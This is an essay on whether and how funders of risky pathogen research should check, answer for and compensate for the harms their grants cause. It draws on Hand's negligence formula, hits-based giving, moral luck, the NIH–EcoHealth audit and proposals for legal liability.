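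"Kind of harm" can still be read broadly or narrowly. Suppose the foundation also pays people to collect viruses from bats. It inspects the laboratory thoroughly, but a field worker catches a virus in a cave and starts an outbreak. The foundation could say that it guarded against laboratory leaks and that this was a different kind of harm. Its critics would have the better argument, because the foundation could have discovered the danger with one question about how the team collected its samples. The foundation would be right, however, if the virus had spread by a route that no specialist had ever considered.

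A harm can be foreseeable without being likely. A project with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a leak will almost certainly not have one, but anyone who reads the proposal can see how a leak could happen.

Deliberate misuse is harder to predict. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, the philosopher Douglas (2014) argues that this is because researchers don't know in advance what they will discover, and nobody knows who will use the discovery or for what. He doesn't think this makes prediction futile, because terrorists are more likely to use a finding if there is a clear way to turn it into a weapon and evidence that some group wants such a weapon than if neither is true. He compares the problem to a government deciding whether its manufacturers may sell arms to rebels in a civil war. The government can't tell where the arms will end up, but few people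 think it may therefore ignore where they might go.

The harms a funder should foresee can also change after it has paid. Evans (2015) recounts in *Dual-use decision making* that in 2001 Australian scientists engineered a mousepox virus that killed every vaccinated mouse and 60 per cent of the mice with genetic resistance. The work might have helped to control plagues of mice, but mousepox is closely related to smallpox, and somebody might apply the same research to a virus that infects people. A funder could reasonably have thought mainly about mice before the experiment but had to consider smallpox as well afterwards, so a check made only before the first payment would not have been enough.

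### What a precaution is worth

Even if a funder could have discovered a danger, it may not have been worth the cost of looking. The usual way to decide this comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge called the *Anna C* had broken loose from her moorings with nobody aboard, and had sunk. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is careless if he omits a precaution for which

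B < P × L.

If the precaution reduces the risk without removing it, P is the reduction in the probability of harm. So people owe others a precaution when its burden is less than the expected harm it prevents.

The foundation in the earlier example gives $2 million to a project with a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $10 billion of harm. Suppose that independent specialists would review the laboratory for $50,000, and that following their advice would halve the risk. The review would save

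½ × 1/10,000 × $10 billion = $500,000

in expected harm, ten times what it costs. A foundation that skipped it to save money would be careless, even if nothing ever escaped.

Now suppose the risk is really 1 in 10 million. The same review saves

½ × 1/10,000,000 × $10 billion = $500,

and the foundation would do better to spend the $50,000 on research. The review pays for itself only if the risk is at least 1 in 100,000.

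Nobody can say with confidence which side of that line a real project falls on. If laboratories had already run 1,000 projects exactly like this one, the chance of having had no leaks would be about 90 per cent at a risk of 1 in 10,000 per project, and 99.99 per cent at a risk of 1 in 10 million. A clean record would therefore barely help to tell the two risks apart. It would take about 300,000 projects without a leak to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below 1 in 100,000, and the experiments that worry people most are usually new. The $10 billion figure and the assumption that a review would halve the risk are also guesses.

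A funder might conclude that it has no reason to pay for the review. But uncertainty can count in favour of checking. Suppose the foundation thinks there is one chance in ten that the risk is 1 in 10,000 and nine chances in ten that it is 1 in 10 million. The expected saving is

(0.1 × $500,000) + (0.9 × $500) = $50,450,

slightly more than the review costs. The foundation can think that the pessimists are probably wrong and still owe outsiders the review.

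This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone can justify any precaution by attaching a small probability to a large enough disaster. The pessimistic figure needs support, such as a record of escapes from similar laboratories or a specialist's warning. The one-in-ten estimate is also a judgement, and a foundation that estimated one in twenty would not pay for the review.

The foundation can also use the formula to decide when to stop checking. If each further review cost $50,000 and halved the remaining risk, the second would save $250,000, the third $125,000, the fourth $62,500 and the fifth only $31,250, so the foundation should pay for four. In practice it should probably stop sooner, because a second team of reviewers would mostly find what the first had found.

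Hand's formula doesn't settle whether the foundation should fund the project. After one review, the project still carries $500,000 of expected harm, which the foundation has to weigh against the good the research might do. Evans shows why it could easily overestimate that good. Some scientists defended experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, arguing that the results would help with vaccines. But a result protects people only if others go on to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture enough of it and get it to the countries where a pandemic is likely to begin. An accidental release can cause harm without any of these steps.

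The formula is also open to a moral objection, because it has the foundation weigh $50,000 of its own money against a risk to other people's lives. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be endangered without their consent will want the foundation to take some precautions that fail Hand's test. That person would find it hard to excuse a foundation for omitting a precaution that passes.

### Whose job is it?

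A foundation might say that checking is the researchers' job because they understand the experiment. The researchers might reply that their job is science and others should decide what is too dangerous.

Douglas criticises the researchers' reply, which he calls scientific isolationism. On this view, people may make decisions about science without morally assessing how others are likely to use the results. One of his examples is Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project to build the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue afterwards about what to do with it.

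Douglas thinks the best argument for isolationism is that a division of moral labour is efficient. A lawyer fights for her own client and relies on the legal system to produce just verdicts. A doctor does her best for her own patient and lets others divide up the health budget. In the same way, scientists could pursue knowledge while specialist bodies assessed the dangers. The specialists would know more about security and ethics, and could assess a whole type of research at once.

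He has two objections. The first is that the arrangement works only if the specialist bodies do their part, and in 2014 he thought many did not. Ethics committees looked mainly at how researchers treated their subjects. Many funders considered the good uses of research when they chose projects, but most did not consider the harmful ones. The second is that even a perfect system would work better if scientists took at least a quick look when the risk was clear and severe. They would rarely need to, and it might prevent something terrible.

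His first objection is awkward for funders, because they are among the bodies that scientists would leave the checking to, and nobody does it if funders leave it to the scientists.

Lev and Keren (2025), in *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, would divide responsibility for the risk of misuse between scientists and others who can make a more complete and less biased assessment, rather than leave it to scientists alone. Scientists are well placed to see how others could misuse their work, but they are prone to misjudge the balance of risks and benefits because of their biases and the limits of what they know. Lev and Keren also object that the precautionary principle, which roughly tells people to guard against serious harm before they have proof of it, gives scientists little guidance about what to do.

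The funder has a reason to spend the $50,000 on outside reviewers with no stake in the experiment or the grant, rather than make that assessment itself. Evans explains that people give too much weight to goods that are close and meaningful to them, such as a scientist's enjoyment of research, and too little to the distant interests of strangers. He applies this to any group that decides alone. A foundation has its own attachments, because the programme officer who found the project wants it to succeed and the trustees may already have announced it.

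The funder still has to make sure that the assessment happens. Williams-Jones observes that governments often regulate a technology only after people have begun to use it. A funder reads the plan before the work starts, when it is easiest to change.

### Power without knowledge

Funders often have a good deal of influence over a project but little understanding of it. Their influence gives them a reason to act, because a laboratory that would ignore a worried neighbour's request may accept it as a condition of a $2 million grant. When funders don't understand the work, there is reason to distrust their judgement, but they aren't excused from asking specialists. A foundation that didn't ask chose to remain ignorant if specialists could have explained the danger for $50,000 and it was reasonable to think the answer worth that much.

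The $500,000 saving depends on the laboratory following the reviewers' advice. If there is only a 10 per cent chance of that, the review saves $50,000 on average, which just covers its cost. A funder whose grantee has other offers therefore has less reason to pay for a review than a funder that supplies most of the grantee's budget. A funder that knows of a danger but can do nothing about it itself has no reason to pay for a review, though it should still warn somebody who can act.

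If the thousand small donors who give $5,000 each to the $5 million project all commissioned separate reviews, they would spend $50 million to learn the same thing. Sharing one review would cost them $50 each and prevent $500 of expected harm for each gift. But every donor may assume somebody else has arranged it. An intermediary that pools the gifts is the obvious organisation to commission the review, and a donor may have done enough by asking whether it has.

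### Three standards for funders

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, summarises its guidance for funders of infectious disease research in *Risky Business*. In the first step, which takes minutes, the funder checks whether a proposal involves a pathogen known to cause epidemics, a change that could make a pathogen more dangerous, or an agent whose risks are unknown but could affect large populations. If it involves none of these, the funder returns to its ordinary review.

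Otherwise the funder moves to a detailed assessment. It asks whether the laboratory can do the work safely, whether the researchers have minimised the risks, whether the public health benefits are substantial and fairly shared, and whether a safer method would do. It also considers the laboratory's safety record, how far the pathogen could spread, and whether the procedures create infectious aerosols. NTI accepts that some proposals should go no further. For the rest, the funder's last step is to reduce the risk, for example by requiring a qualified biosafety officer and a plan for unexpected results with serious consequences. Such a plan would have helped anyone funding the mousepox work.

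The guidance lets a funder begin without quantifying the risk. NTI says funders don't need to be biosecurity experts to use it. This is plausible for the first step, but a funder that can't tell whether a safer method would answer the same scientific question will need to hire somebody who can.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, has a similar policy, updated in June 2026. The *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* covers accidental release as well as deliberate misuse. It also distinguishes dangerous research from research that is "high risk" only because it may not work. This distinction matters for hits-based giving because a funder can accept many failed projects and still be strict about preventing the escape of viruses.

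UKRI expects researchers to consider safer methods first and to show that the benefits significantly outweigh the risks. Expert reviewers must raise any concerns. UKRI may then seek further advice, require a formal risk assessment, or make funding conditional on a safety committee's approval. Grant holders must report any significant increase in risk during the project, and UKRI can reserve the right to follow up on how they are managing it. For work abroad, researchers must follow British or local rules, whichever are stricter.

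The process is weakest where it relies on applicants to identify the danger in their own proposals, which Lev and Keren think scientists do badly. UKRI encourages applicants to get independent advice but does not require it. It does promise that declaring a risk will not prejudice the funding decision, which removes one reason to hide it. Expert reviewers may also notice what an applicant has missed.

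The expenditure responsibility described earlier also sets a legal standard for some grants by American private foundations, but its purpose is different. Besides tracking the money and reporting on it, the foundation must make an inquiry before the grant and sign a written agreement with the grantee, according to the law firm Adler & Colvin. A foundation that fails in these duties may owe a tax on the grant. In 1989 the US Tax Court ruled against the Hans S. Mannheimer Charitable Trust, which had overseen its grantee as the law required but had not documented this properly.

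The inquiry before the grant covers the grantee's history, management and practices, but the IRS says its purpose is to give reasonable assurance that the grantee will use the money as intended. *Violations of expenditure responsibility requirements*, the IRS's guidance, allows a grantee to depart from its original budget if the money still serves the purpose of the grant. A laboratory could therefore spend its safety budget on the virus experiment without breaking the rule, unless the grant agreement forbade it.

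The Council on Foundations' *What is Expenditure Responsibility?* describes the procedure as a way to ensure that foundations' money goes only to charitable purposes. The procedure does not cover public safety. But the foundation must already have the right to inspect the grantee's books, so adding a right to inspect the laboratory would not be a large change.

### The 2023 audit of the NIH and EcoHealth

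The NIH and EcoHealth Alliance both had procedures for supervising dangerous research. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH, examined how well they followed them. *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) covers three NIH awards to EcoHealth between 2014 and 2021, worth about $8 million. EcoHealth passed on $1.8 million of this to eight organisations, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The auditors interviewed officials, read their correspondence and reports, and checked 150 transactions.

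In 2016 the NIH asked EcoHealth whether its plan to create hybrid coronaviruses fell under a government pause on funding certain gain-of-function research. EcoHealth replied that the viruses were very unlikely to cause disease. It offered to stop and tell the NIH immediately if any grew much better than expected. The NIH decided the pause did not apply and made the offer a condition of the grant. By 2018, EcoHealth had to notify the NIH immediately if an experiment produced a virus whose growth was more than ten times that of the natural strain.

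This was a sensible way to deal with a risk that nobody could estimate. The NIH and EcoHealth had to agree only on what a worrying result would look like, not on how likely it was. But the condition was useful only if EcoHealth reported such a result and the NIH paid attention.

EcoHealth's report for the year ending in May 2019 was due by the end of that September, but EcoHealth didn't submit it until 3 August 2021. Under the department's rules, NIH staff should have followed up on a late report within 30 days, but the auditors found no sign that anyone had asked for it before July 2021. After reading the report, the NIH concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had exceeded the threshold.

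EcoHealth disputes much of this. It says it uploaded the report in July 2019 and that the NIH's system then locked it out because the NIH had renewed the grant. The auditors confirmed that EcoHealth had started the report that month and had contacted the NIH about it, but found no evidence that it had mentioned trouble with the system. EcoHealth also denies that the virus showed enhanced growth, and says it had already described the same experiment in the previous year's report. The NIH could not tell whether it was the same experiment. The HHS Office of Inspector General agreed with the NIH that an annual report is not immediate notification, but found that the NIH had never clearly told EcoHealth how to give such notification or how soon.

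In November 2021 the NIH asked EcoHealth for the Wuhan institute's original laboratory notebooks and electronic files, which EcoHealth had the right to examine under its agreement with the institute. EcoHealth's staff had met the institute's at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019 and had travelled to Wuhan every year. Yet the institute did not respond to EcoHealth's request, and the NIH had no direct relationship with the institute that would have let it insist. The NIH had also stopped the institute's funding about a year and a half earlier, so neither funder had much left to withhold. They might have had more success if they had collected the notebooks routinely while they were still paying. After the outbreak, the institute may not have been free to decide alone whether to hand over the records, since the auditors thought its failure to respond was consistent with China's overall response.

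The auditors had more success checking the accounts, where they found $89,171 of improper spending, including a charge as small as $5 for an alcoholic drink on a 2015 hotel bill.

None of this is evidence about where COVID-19 came from. The auditors did not assess the experiments or decide whether they were gain-of-function research. The NIH told them it did not believe the experiments in either year's report were associated with the pandemic or the virus that caused it, though the NIH had an obvious interest in saying so. The audit also doesn't show that a punctual report would have prevented anything, since even a punctual report would have arrived four months after the year it described. The auditors claimed only that, with better oversight, the NIH might have acted sooner to reduce the risks of this type of research.

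The NIH's failure to follow up on the report is still hard to defend under Hand's formula. Suppose a reminder takes $50 of an official's time and reduces the risk of a $10 billion disaster by a tenth. Even if the risk is only 1 in 10 million, the reminder prevents $100 in expected harm. A funder may need a good estimate of the risk before paying for a $50,000 review, but it can decide to send a reminder without one.

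Reports from grantees other than EcoHealth also went missing. In another audit, *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required*, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that about three-quarters of the audit reports due from foreign grant recipients never reached the NIH.

In August 2022 the NIH told EcoHealth that it would require inspections of EcoHealth's subgrantees' facilities every six months. The HHS Office of Inspector General made 15 recommendations, including one to define "immediate notification". The NIH told the auditors that within 90 days of their report it would act on that recommendation, the only one that a federal database of audits lists as open.

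## Does a good overall record excuse a grant that did great harm?

Suppose the foundation in the running example did everything anyone could reasonably ask. It paid for the outside review, the laboratory followed the advice, and a virus escaped anyway. The foundation's other grants have saved thousands of lives. Its defenders could say that anyone who funds risky research will have some bad results, so people should judge the foundation by its whole record, or by how well it made the decision, not by one disaster.

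### The case for hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, explained the reasoning behind this defence in 2016. It wanted to do as much good as it could, so it was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. It compared two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other had a 90 per cent chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Open Philanthropy considered the two equally promising, because a tenth of 5,000 is 500.

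It also argued from historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that many people believe led to the Green Revolution and saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. A portfolio with one such success and many failures would still do a lot of good per dollar. Venture capitalists invest on the same principle. Philanthropists may be even better placed to do this, because they don't have to make a profit or justify their choices to a wide audience.

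If this is right, we can learn very little about a funder from one failed grant. A funder with no failures is probably too cautious. Critics who attacked every failure would push funders towards safe projects that somebody else would have paid for.

Open Philanthropy did not claim that this reasoning excuses grants that hurt people. It recommended deciding how cautious to be by considering how much damage a misguided project could do. But a funder whose grant ended in disaster could easily use the same reasoning as an excuse.

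### From failing to doing harm

The failed grant in Open Philanthropy's example accomplishes nothing. *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, a forum post that proposed a study of the question, also treats failures as grants with zero impact. A grant that fails in this way loses the funder's money but leaves everyone else where they were, whereas a harmful grant makes other people worse off.

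The comparison with venture capital also fails here. An investor who buys shares in a start-up can lose only what the shares cost, so one big success can pay for many failures, but the foundation's $2 million grant could do $10 billion of harm.

The funder is now called Coefficient Giving, and the current version of its statement, *Hits-Based Giving*, is more explicit about this. The funder accepts that nearly all ambitious grants carry some chance of a negative outcome, and it looks for projects whose worst case is "acceptable". But the statement's example of a bad outcome is an advocacy campaign that sets back its own cause, and the disappointments it lists, as described, injured no outsiders: gene-drive research that has not yet saved anyone from malaria, pandemic policies that never received most of the proposed money, and scientific projects that stalled or led nowhere.

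A clean record is weak evidence that a funder handles rare dangers well, just as it is for a laboratory. Suppose a funder has made more than 6,000 grants, as Coefficient Giving has, and 60 of them each carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster. Even if the funder had chosen all 60 carelessly, almost certainly none would have led to disaster.

A good overall record can hide great harm to one group of people. For example, a foundation might make ten grants of $2 million each. Eight achieve nothing, one produces a treatment worth $200 million to a million patients, and one ends in a leak that does $60 million of harm to the thousand residents of a town.

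| Who | Total gain or loss | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation | −$20 million | |
| A million patients | +$200 million | +$200 |
| A thousand residents | −$60 million | −$60,000 |
| Everyone together | +$120 million | |

The world is $120 million better off, but each resident is $59,800 worse off, even if they all need the treatment too. The patients could pay the residents $60 million and still be $140 million ahead, but nobody will ask them to.

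The successful grant also didn't depend on the harmful one. Without the leak and the grant that led to it, the total would have been $182 million. The foundation can reply that it had no way of knowing which grant was which. Suppose that each of the ten had a 10 per cent chance of producing the treatment and a 10 per cent chance of causing the leak. Each then had an expected value of

(0.1 × $200 million) − (0.1 × $60 million) − $2 million = $12 million.

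On those figures all ten grants were good bets, at least if one only adds up gains and losses. But the foundation would have had the same record if nine of the grants had been harmless and specialists had told it that the tenth would almost certainly end in a leak. So the overall record doesn't show whether the foundation was unlucky or reckless. That depends on how it decided to make the harmful grant, and the other nine hardly matter to that question.

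### People who never agreed to the bet

When a funder decides whether the worst case is acceptable, it is deciding for the residents of the town, who, unlike investors in a venture fund, did not choose to take the risk.

Still, nobody can get consent from everyone they put at risk. A driver endangers hundreds of strangers on an ordinary trip, and a rule requiring such consent would end driving and much useful research. A defender of the foundation could say it is enough that people would have agreed beforehand. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,001,000 patients and residents could expect to gain about $140 from the portfolio, so it would be reasonable to agree.

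This is probably the best argument for imposing such a risk without asking, but it has two weaknesses. First, the residents did not have an equal chance of being in anyone's position, because they lived near the laboratory, as the foundation could have seen on a map. Second, the stakes were large, and Robert Adams (2014) points out in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that forcing people to make large bets can be unjust even if the odds are fair. A person may sensibly refuse to risk $60,000 for a likely gain of $200.

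Driving is also different because most people who face the danger impose it on others too. The residents don't expose the foundation's trustees to any comparable danger. And society tries to limit the danger of driving. As Adams notes, it requires licences, makes traffic laws and holds drivers liable for some of the damage they do.

The lack of consent therefore doesn't prove that the grant was wrong, but it makes it harder to justify leaving the residents to bear the losses.

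### Two identical grants

Imagine two foundations that each give $2 million to a laboratory after equally careful checks. The laboratories are equally safe, but in one of them a technician tears a glove and starts an outbreak. Does the foundation that funded that laboratory deserve more blame than the other?

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this kind of question famous in the 1970s under the name of moral luck. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, uses the term for cases in which we judge someone for what he did even though an important part of it was outside his control. Such judgments conflict with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle, that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. Most people seem to break this principle even though they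 find it obvious.

Nagel gives the example of a truck driver who runs over a child. If the driver is entirely without fault, he will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. If he had neglected to have his brakes checked and this contributed to the accident, he will blame himself for the death, though he would have blamed himself only slightly for the same neglect if no child had run out. Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence we seem to multiply the fault by the seriousness of the outcome. By that rule, a careful foundation deserves no blame whatever happens, because its fault is zero. But if two foundations both skipped the $50,000 review and only one of their grants did great harm, the foundation that made that grant deserves much more blame than the other.

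Nagel thought that decisions under uncertainty were even more exposed to luck. When Chamberlain signed the Munich agreement, or when the American colonists declared independence, they had no option that would have put them beyond reproach whatever happened. On Nagel's view, the result can change the overall verdict on a decision from good to bad. This is awkward for hits-based giving, which depends on the idea that a decision can be good even if it turns out badly.

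Williams's main example is the painter Gauguin, whom he imagined deserting his family for his art. Dan-Cohen (2007) explains in *Luck and Identity* that, for Williams, only Gauguin's success, which was partly luck, could redeem this dubious choice, and a successful Gauguin would be unable to regret it. But his family could still regret the choice however well he painted, and the residents of the town could still regret the grant however well the funder's other grants turned out. A funder that hopes to justify its gambles by their lucky results must also accept that it can be condemned for harm that was partly bad luck.

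One argument for blaming the two foundations equally uses a distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Michael Zimmerman, between how many things someone is responsible for and how responsible they are. The unlucky foundation is responsible for more things, including an outbreak, but it isn't necessarily more responsible or a worse foundation. We may also judge a decision careless because it ended badly. In experiments by Kneer and Machery that the encyclopedia describes, people who compared two stories that differed only in outcome tended to blame both characters equally. People who read only one story blamed the character more when it ended in harm, but almost entirely because they thought the character had been more negligent.

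After a real outbreak, people see only one case. To be fair to the foundation, an investigator would compare its grant with a dozen similar grants that ended harmlessly and ask whether the decision looked any worse. The experiments show how people judge rather than how they should, but they do weaken the case for moral luck, because much of that case rests on the observation that people seem to believe in it.

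It seems more defensible to blame equally careless foundations equally, even if only one of them funded a laboratory that leaked a virus. On this view, people should judge a foundation's decisions and ignore the results, so the foundation can't use its successful grants to excuse a harmful one. Those successes were partly luck too.

### Repair without fault

Two foundations can be equally free of blame and still have different obligations. Adams argues that it is often right to risk an outcome that it would be wrong to choose. Someone who reasonably takes such a risk is responsible for it and may have to help put things right if it turns out badly. Nagel thought that holding people accountable for everything they cause resembled strict liability and seemed "irrational as a moral position", but he was discussing blame. Adams leaves blame and punishment aside and asks what the person should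 do next.

One answer starts from agent-regret, Williams's term for what a blameless driver feels after killing a child. Unlike a bystander, who regrets that the child died, the driver regrets his own part in the death. According to Sussman (2014), Williams expects the driver to want to apologise and offer compensation. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* distinguishes agent-regret from guilt, which belongs to wrongful behaviour. In a similar example that Adams takes from Tony Honoré, a pedestrian darts into the road entirely through his own fault, but the driver must still stop, send for an ambulance and help. Adams sees this as an extension of the driver's existing duty to protect other people from his driving.

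The foundation had a duty to check the laboratory before the leak, so on this account it also has duties afterwards. It could promptly say what it funded, hand over its files and help pay for treatment, rather than only express sadness as a bystander would.

However, a fitting feeling doesn't give anyone else a right. Susan Wolf, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, thinks there is a "nameless virtue" in taking responsibility for consequences beyond one's fault, but she compares it to generosity, which involves giving more than justice requires, so the residents can't demand it. Adams offers a firmer basis for their claim, because he thinks responsibility for outcomes rests mostly on people's need to count on each other. Even so, the residents were counting on somebody to keep the laboratory safe, and they had probably never heard of the foundation.

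Another answer appeals to fairness. Honoré, as Adams quotes him, thought it fair that people who stand to gain from an uncertain situation they chose to enter, or have some control over, should also bear its losses. The opposite arrangement is "Heads, I win; Tails, you lose". The principle applies even to a foundation that made no money from a harmful grant, because it got the research it wanted by exposing other people to danger.

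The two identical foundations raise a harder problem for this argument. They imposed the same risk, so it is hard to see why fairness would make one pay for everything and the other for nothing. Keating's *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* retells a story about two drivers, Fate and Fortune, that makes the same point about accident law. The story comes from Waldron's *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss* (1995), which asks whether liability can be fair once insurance softens its effect on the people who have to pay. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann's *Accident Law for Egalitarians* (2006) questions the fairness of the present system, using the distinction between burdens people choose and burdens that come from fate.

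Funders could answer the objection by sharing the cost in advance. If they paid $1 million, the expected harm, into a fund for each of 10,000 projects like the one in the running example, the fund would collect $10 billion, enough to cover the one disaster expected among them. Lucky and unlucky funders would pay the same amount. Adams thinks it fair to pass on a risk through insurance, and he says responsible people provide in advance for those they may harm. Fairness therefore gives both foundations a duty to contribute before anything happens, and both are at fault if neither made any provision. It gives much less support to charging the unlucky one afterwards.

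Finally, a funder that claims a share of the credit for its grantees' discoveries can't consistently say, after a leak, that the research was entirely the researchers' business. Coefficient Giving claims such a share when it says its early support helped David Baker's laboratory build the protein-design tools that contributed to his 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and it may well be right.

The foundation could, however, become consistent by giving up the credit, which would do nothing for the residents. An anonymous donor never takes credit, yet imposes just as much risk. Adams himself says that responsibility for good outcomes needs "a rather different discussion", so he does not assume that praise and repair go together. Having taken credit is a good reason for the foundation to list the leak beside its successes, but not much of a reason to make it pay $60 million.

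Supporters of hits-based giving can object to all three arguments that compensation is a poor use of charitable money. With $60 million, the foundation could make thirty more grants like the original ten, with a total expected value of $360 million. A funder that cared only about expected value would therefore never compensate anyone. It would also expect the thirty new grants to cause three more leaks, and could refuse to compensate those victims for the same reason. A driver who had injured a pedestrian could likewise say that a good charity would do more with his money than the pedestrian would, but very few people would think this settled what he owed.

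## Should the law make funders liable more often?

A foundation may have a moral duty to help people injured by its grantee's research, but current law seldom requires it to. Some lawyers and scientists want courts to impose liability for dangerous research more readily. Their proposals mostly concern the people who do the research, and extending liability to funders requires a separate argument.

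### What LASST asked the courts to do

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) prepared a friend-of-the-court brief for the appeal in *McKinniss* with the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, the molecular biologist Alina Chan and the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos. LASST was worried about Justice Eisenpress's reasons for dismissing the case, including her statement that laboratory accidents are rare, though it was not trying to change who won. A later judge could take her reasons to mean that strict liability never applies to scientific research, however dangerous.

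According to LASST, the brief argued that accidents are more common than people think, that new technology is making them more likely, and that the dangers of some research on pandemic pathogens almost certainly outweigh its benefits. It urged the judges to let later courts decide each case on the facts of the project.

The New York Appellate Division refused to accept the brief and gave no reasons. LASST, Lipsitch and Lentzos also appear as friends of the court in the Second Circuit's *Heath v. EcoHealth Alliance* (2025), but the judges did not discuss their arguments. LASST still got part of what it wanted from *Golden*, because the Appellate Division ruled only on "mere funding" and a later court can still find that the experiments themselves are abnormally dangerous.

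LASST argues that anyone who conducts research on pandemic pathogens at an inappropriate biosafety level should be strictly liable for any harm that results. (There are four levels, and the fourth is for the most dangerous pathogens.) LASST proposes no rule for funders, so a foundation that only paid for the work could still defend itself as EcoHealth did.

The condition about biosafety levels also fits badly with strict liability, which is meant for activities that reasonable care can't make safe. If a laboratory worked at level 2 when it should have worked at level 3, reasonable care would have reduced the risk, and a judge could tell the plaintiff to sue for negligence instead. LASST would have a stronger argument for strict liability if it applied to experiments that remain very dangerous even at level 4.

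### Research that federal rules miss

LASST wants strict liability because most American rules on dangerous pathogen research apply only to federally funded work. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) confirms that federal policy generally leaves out privately funded research. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the possession, use and transfer of certain pathogens and toxins. LASST objects that the programme relies on a fixed list that officials update only every two years.

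The gap has narrowed since LASST wrote. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must check all their projects for dangerous gain-of-function research and report each year any that other funders support. But the policy bans only federal funding of such research and places no duties on private funders. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. The US government accepts that it would need new legislation to stop all of this research.

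So federal officials would probably hear about the project if the foundation in the running example gave its $2 million to a large university, but they might not if it gave the money to an independent laboratory with no federal grants.

LASST's rule could make that laboratory more careful without involving the foundation, but only if the laboratory had assets to lose. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. A laboratory with $5 million in assets is judgment-proof against a $10 billion claim. This limit on what laboratories can pay is the main practical reason to make the funder liable, since the funder chose the laboratory and may have much more money.

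Alexander (2025), a litigation lawyer who wrote about *Heath*, thinks it would be "quite a reach" to extend strict liability to the funding of biomedical research. He is right about existing law, but a negligence rule would be a smaller change, since the funder would be liable only for its own careless choice.

### The incentive to avoid control

Current law gives funders a reason to supervise less. Suppose two foundations fund equally dangerous projects. One pays $50,000 for an outside review, requires the laboratory to follow the reviewers' advice, and reserves the right to inspect the building and stop the work. The other sends the money and asks only for an annual report.

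If a virus escapes from both laboratories, the plaintiffs can argue that the first foundation had control and therefore owed them a duty of care, but they have almost no case against the second. The first foundation should still win if it was careful, but it may have to go to trial to prove this. A judge would probably dismiss the claim against the second before anyone looked at its files.

Insurers have faced a similar problem. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court held an insurer liable to workers hurt when a hoist fell, because the insurer had chosen to inspect the building site and had done so carelessly. Legislators in several states later protected insurers that carry out safety inspections, so that they would keep inspecting.

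The problem for research funders is easy to exaggerate. A foundation can commission a review without taking control of a laboratory, and the Army in *Barrett* had the right to audit the hospital's work without becoming liable for its doctors. Funders also have other reasons to supervise, such as protecting their reputations. But a cautious lawyer would probably advise a foundation to give up its rights to inspect the laboratory and to stop the work, which are the rights most likely to protect outsiders.

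### Would a duty based on knowledge be better?

A court could instead ask what the funder knew about the danger. Susan Heath alleged that EcoHealth "knew or should have known" about serious biosafety problems in Wuhan. The allegation did not help her under New York's present rule, but judges made that rule, so the state's highest court could change it without legislation.

If the duty depended only on what the funder actually knew, funders could avoid it by not asking. Programme officers would learn to keep their worries out of emails, and funders would be reluctant to commission reviews that might find problems.

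The words "should have known" deal with much of this problem. If a reasonable funder would have asked a question, a funder that didn't ask would be in the same position as one that asked and heard the answer. The biosafety level in LASST's proposal is a good example of something to ask about, because a funder can ask the researchers which level they will use and ask a specialist whether it is adequate.

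The duty would also have to require something the funder can do. A foundation can't stop a technician from tearing a glove, but before it pays, it can refuse the grant or make it conditional on safer methods. It would therefore be negligent if it funded a project that a reasonable funder would have refused or made safer. Judge Penn accepted a claim much like this in *Orlikow*.

Such a duty would remove most of the advantage of avoiding oversight, but a funder that checked the project and then left it unsupervised would still have fewer duties than one that supervised the work and became responsible for how well it did so. A legislature could fix this, as legislatures have for insurers, by providing that a funder does not become liable merely because it inspects a laboratory or can stop the work. The duty should also depend on the funder's role, so that it falls on an intermediary that pools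 small gifts rather than on each donor.

### The case against wider liability

The judges in the EcoHealth cases feared that liability would discourage useful research, and there is some evidence that regulation has done so. In *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (Undark, 2024), scientists say that changing policies delayed or discouraged even lower-risk studies of influenza and coronaviruses before COVID-19. *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports a fear that the newest restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Many of these critics work in the affected fields. Liability also differs from a funding ban, because a funder that might be liable can still support research it thinks is worth the risk. But the critics' experience suggests that a rule aimed at a few dangerous experiments can discourage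 safer ones, particularly if funders can't tell which experiments it covers.

Supporters of liability can reply that it is meant to discourage funders from supporting projects whose expected harm exceeds their expected benefits. A stronger objection is that the funder would pay for the harm but receive none of the benefits, since patients saved by a vaccine don't pay the foundation that funded the early research. A company in that position would abandon too many good projects. A foundation should abandon fewer of them, because it gives money away to produce such benefits and can weigh them against the damages it expects to pay. But trustees who fear losing the whole endowment may give the damages too much weight.

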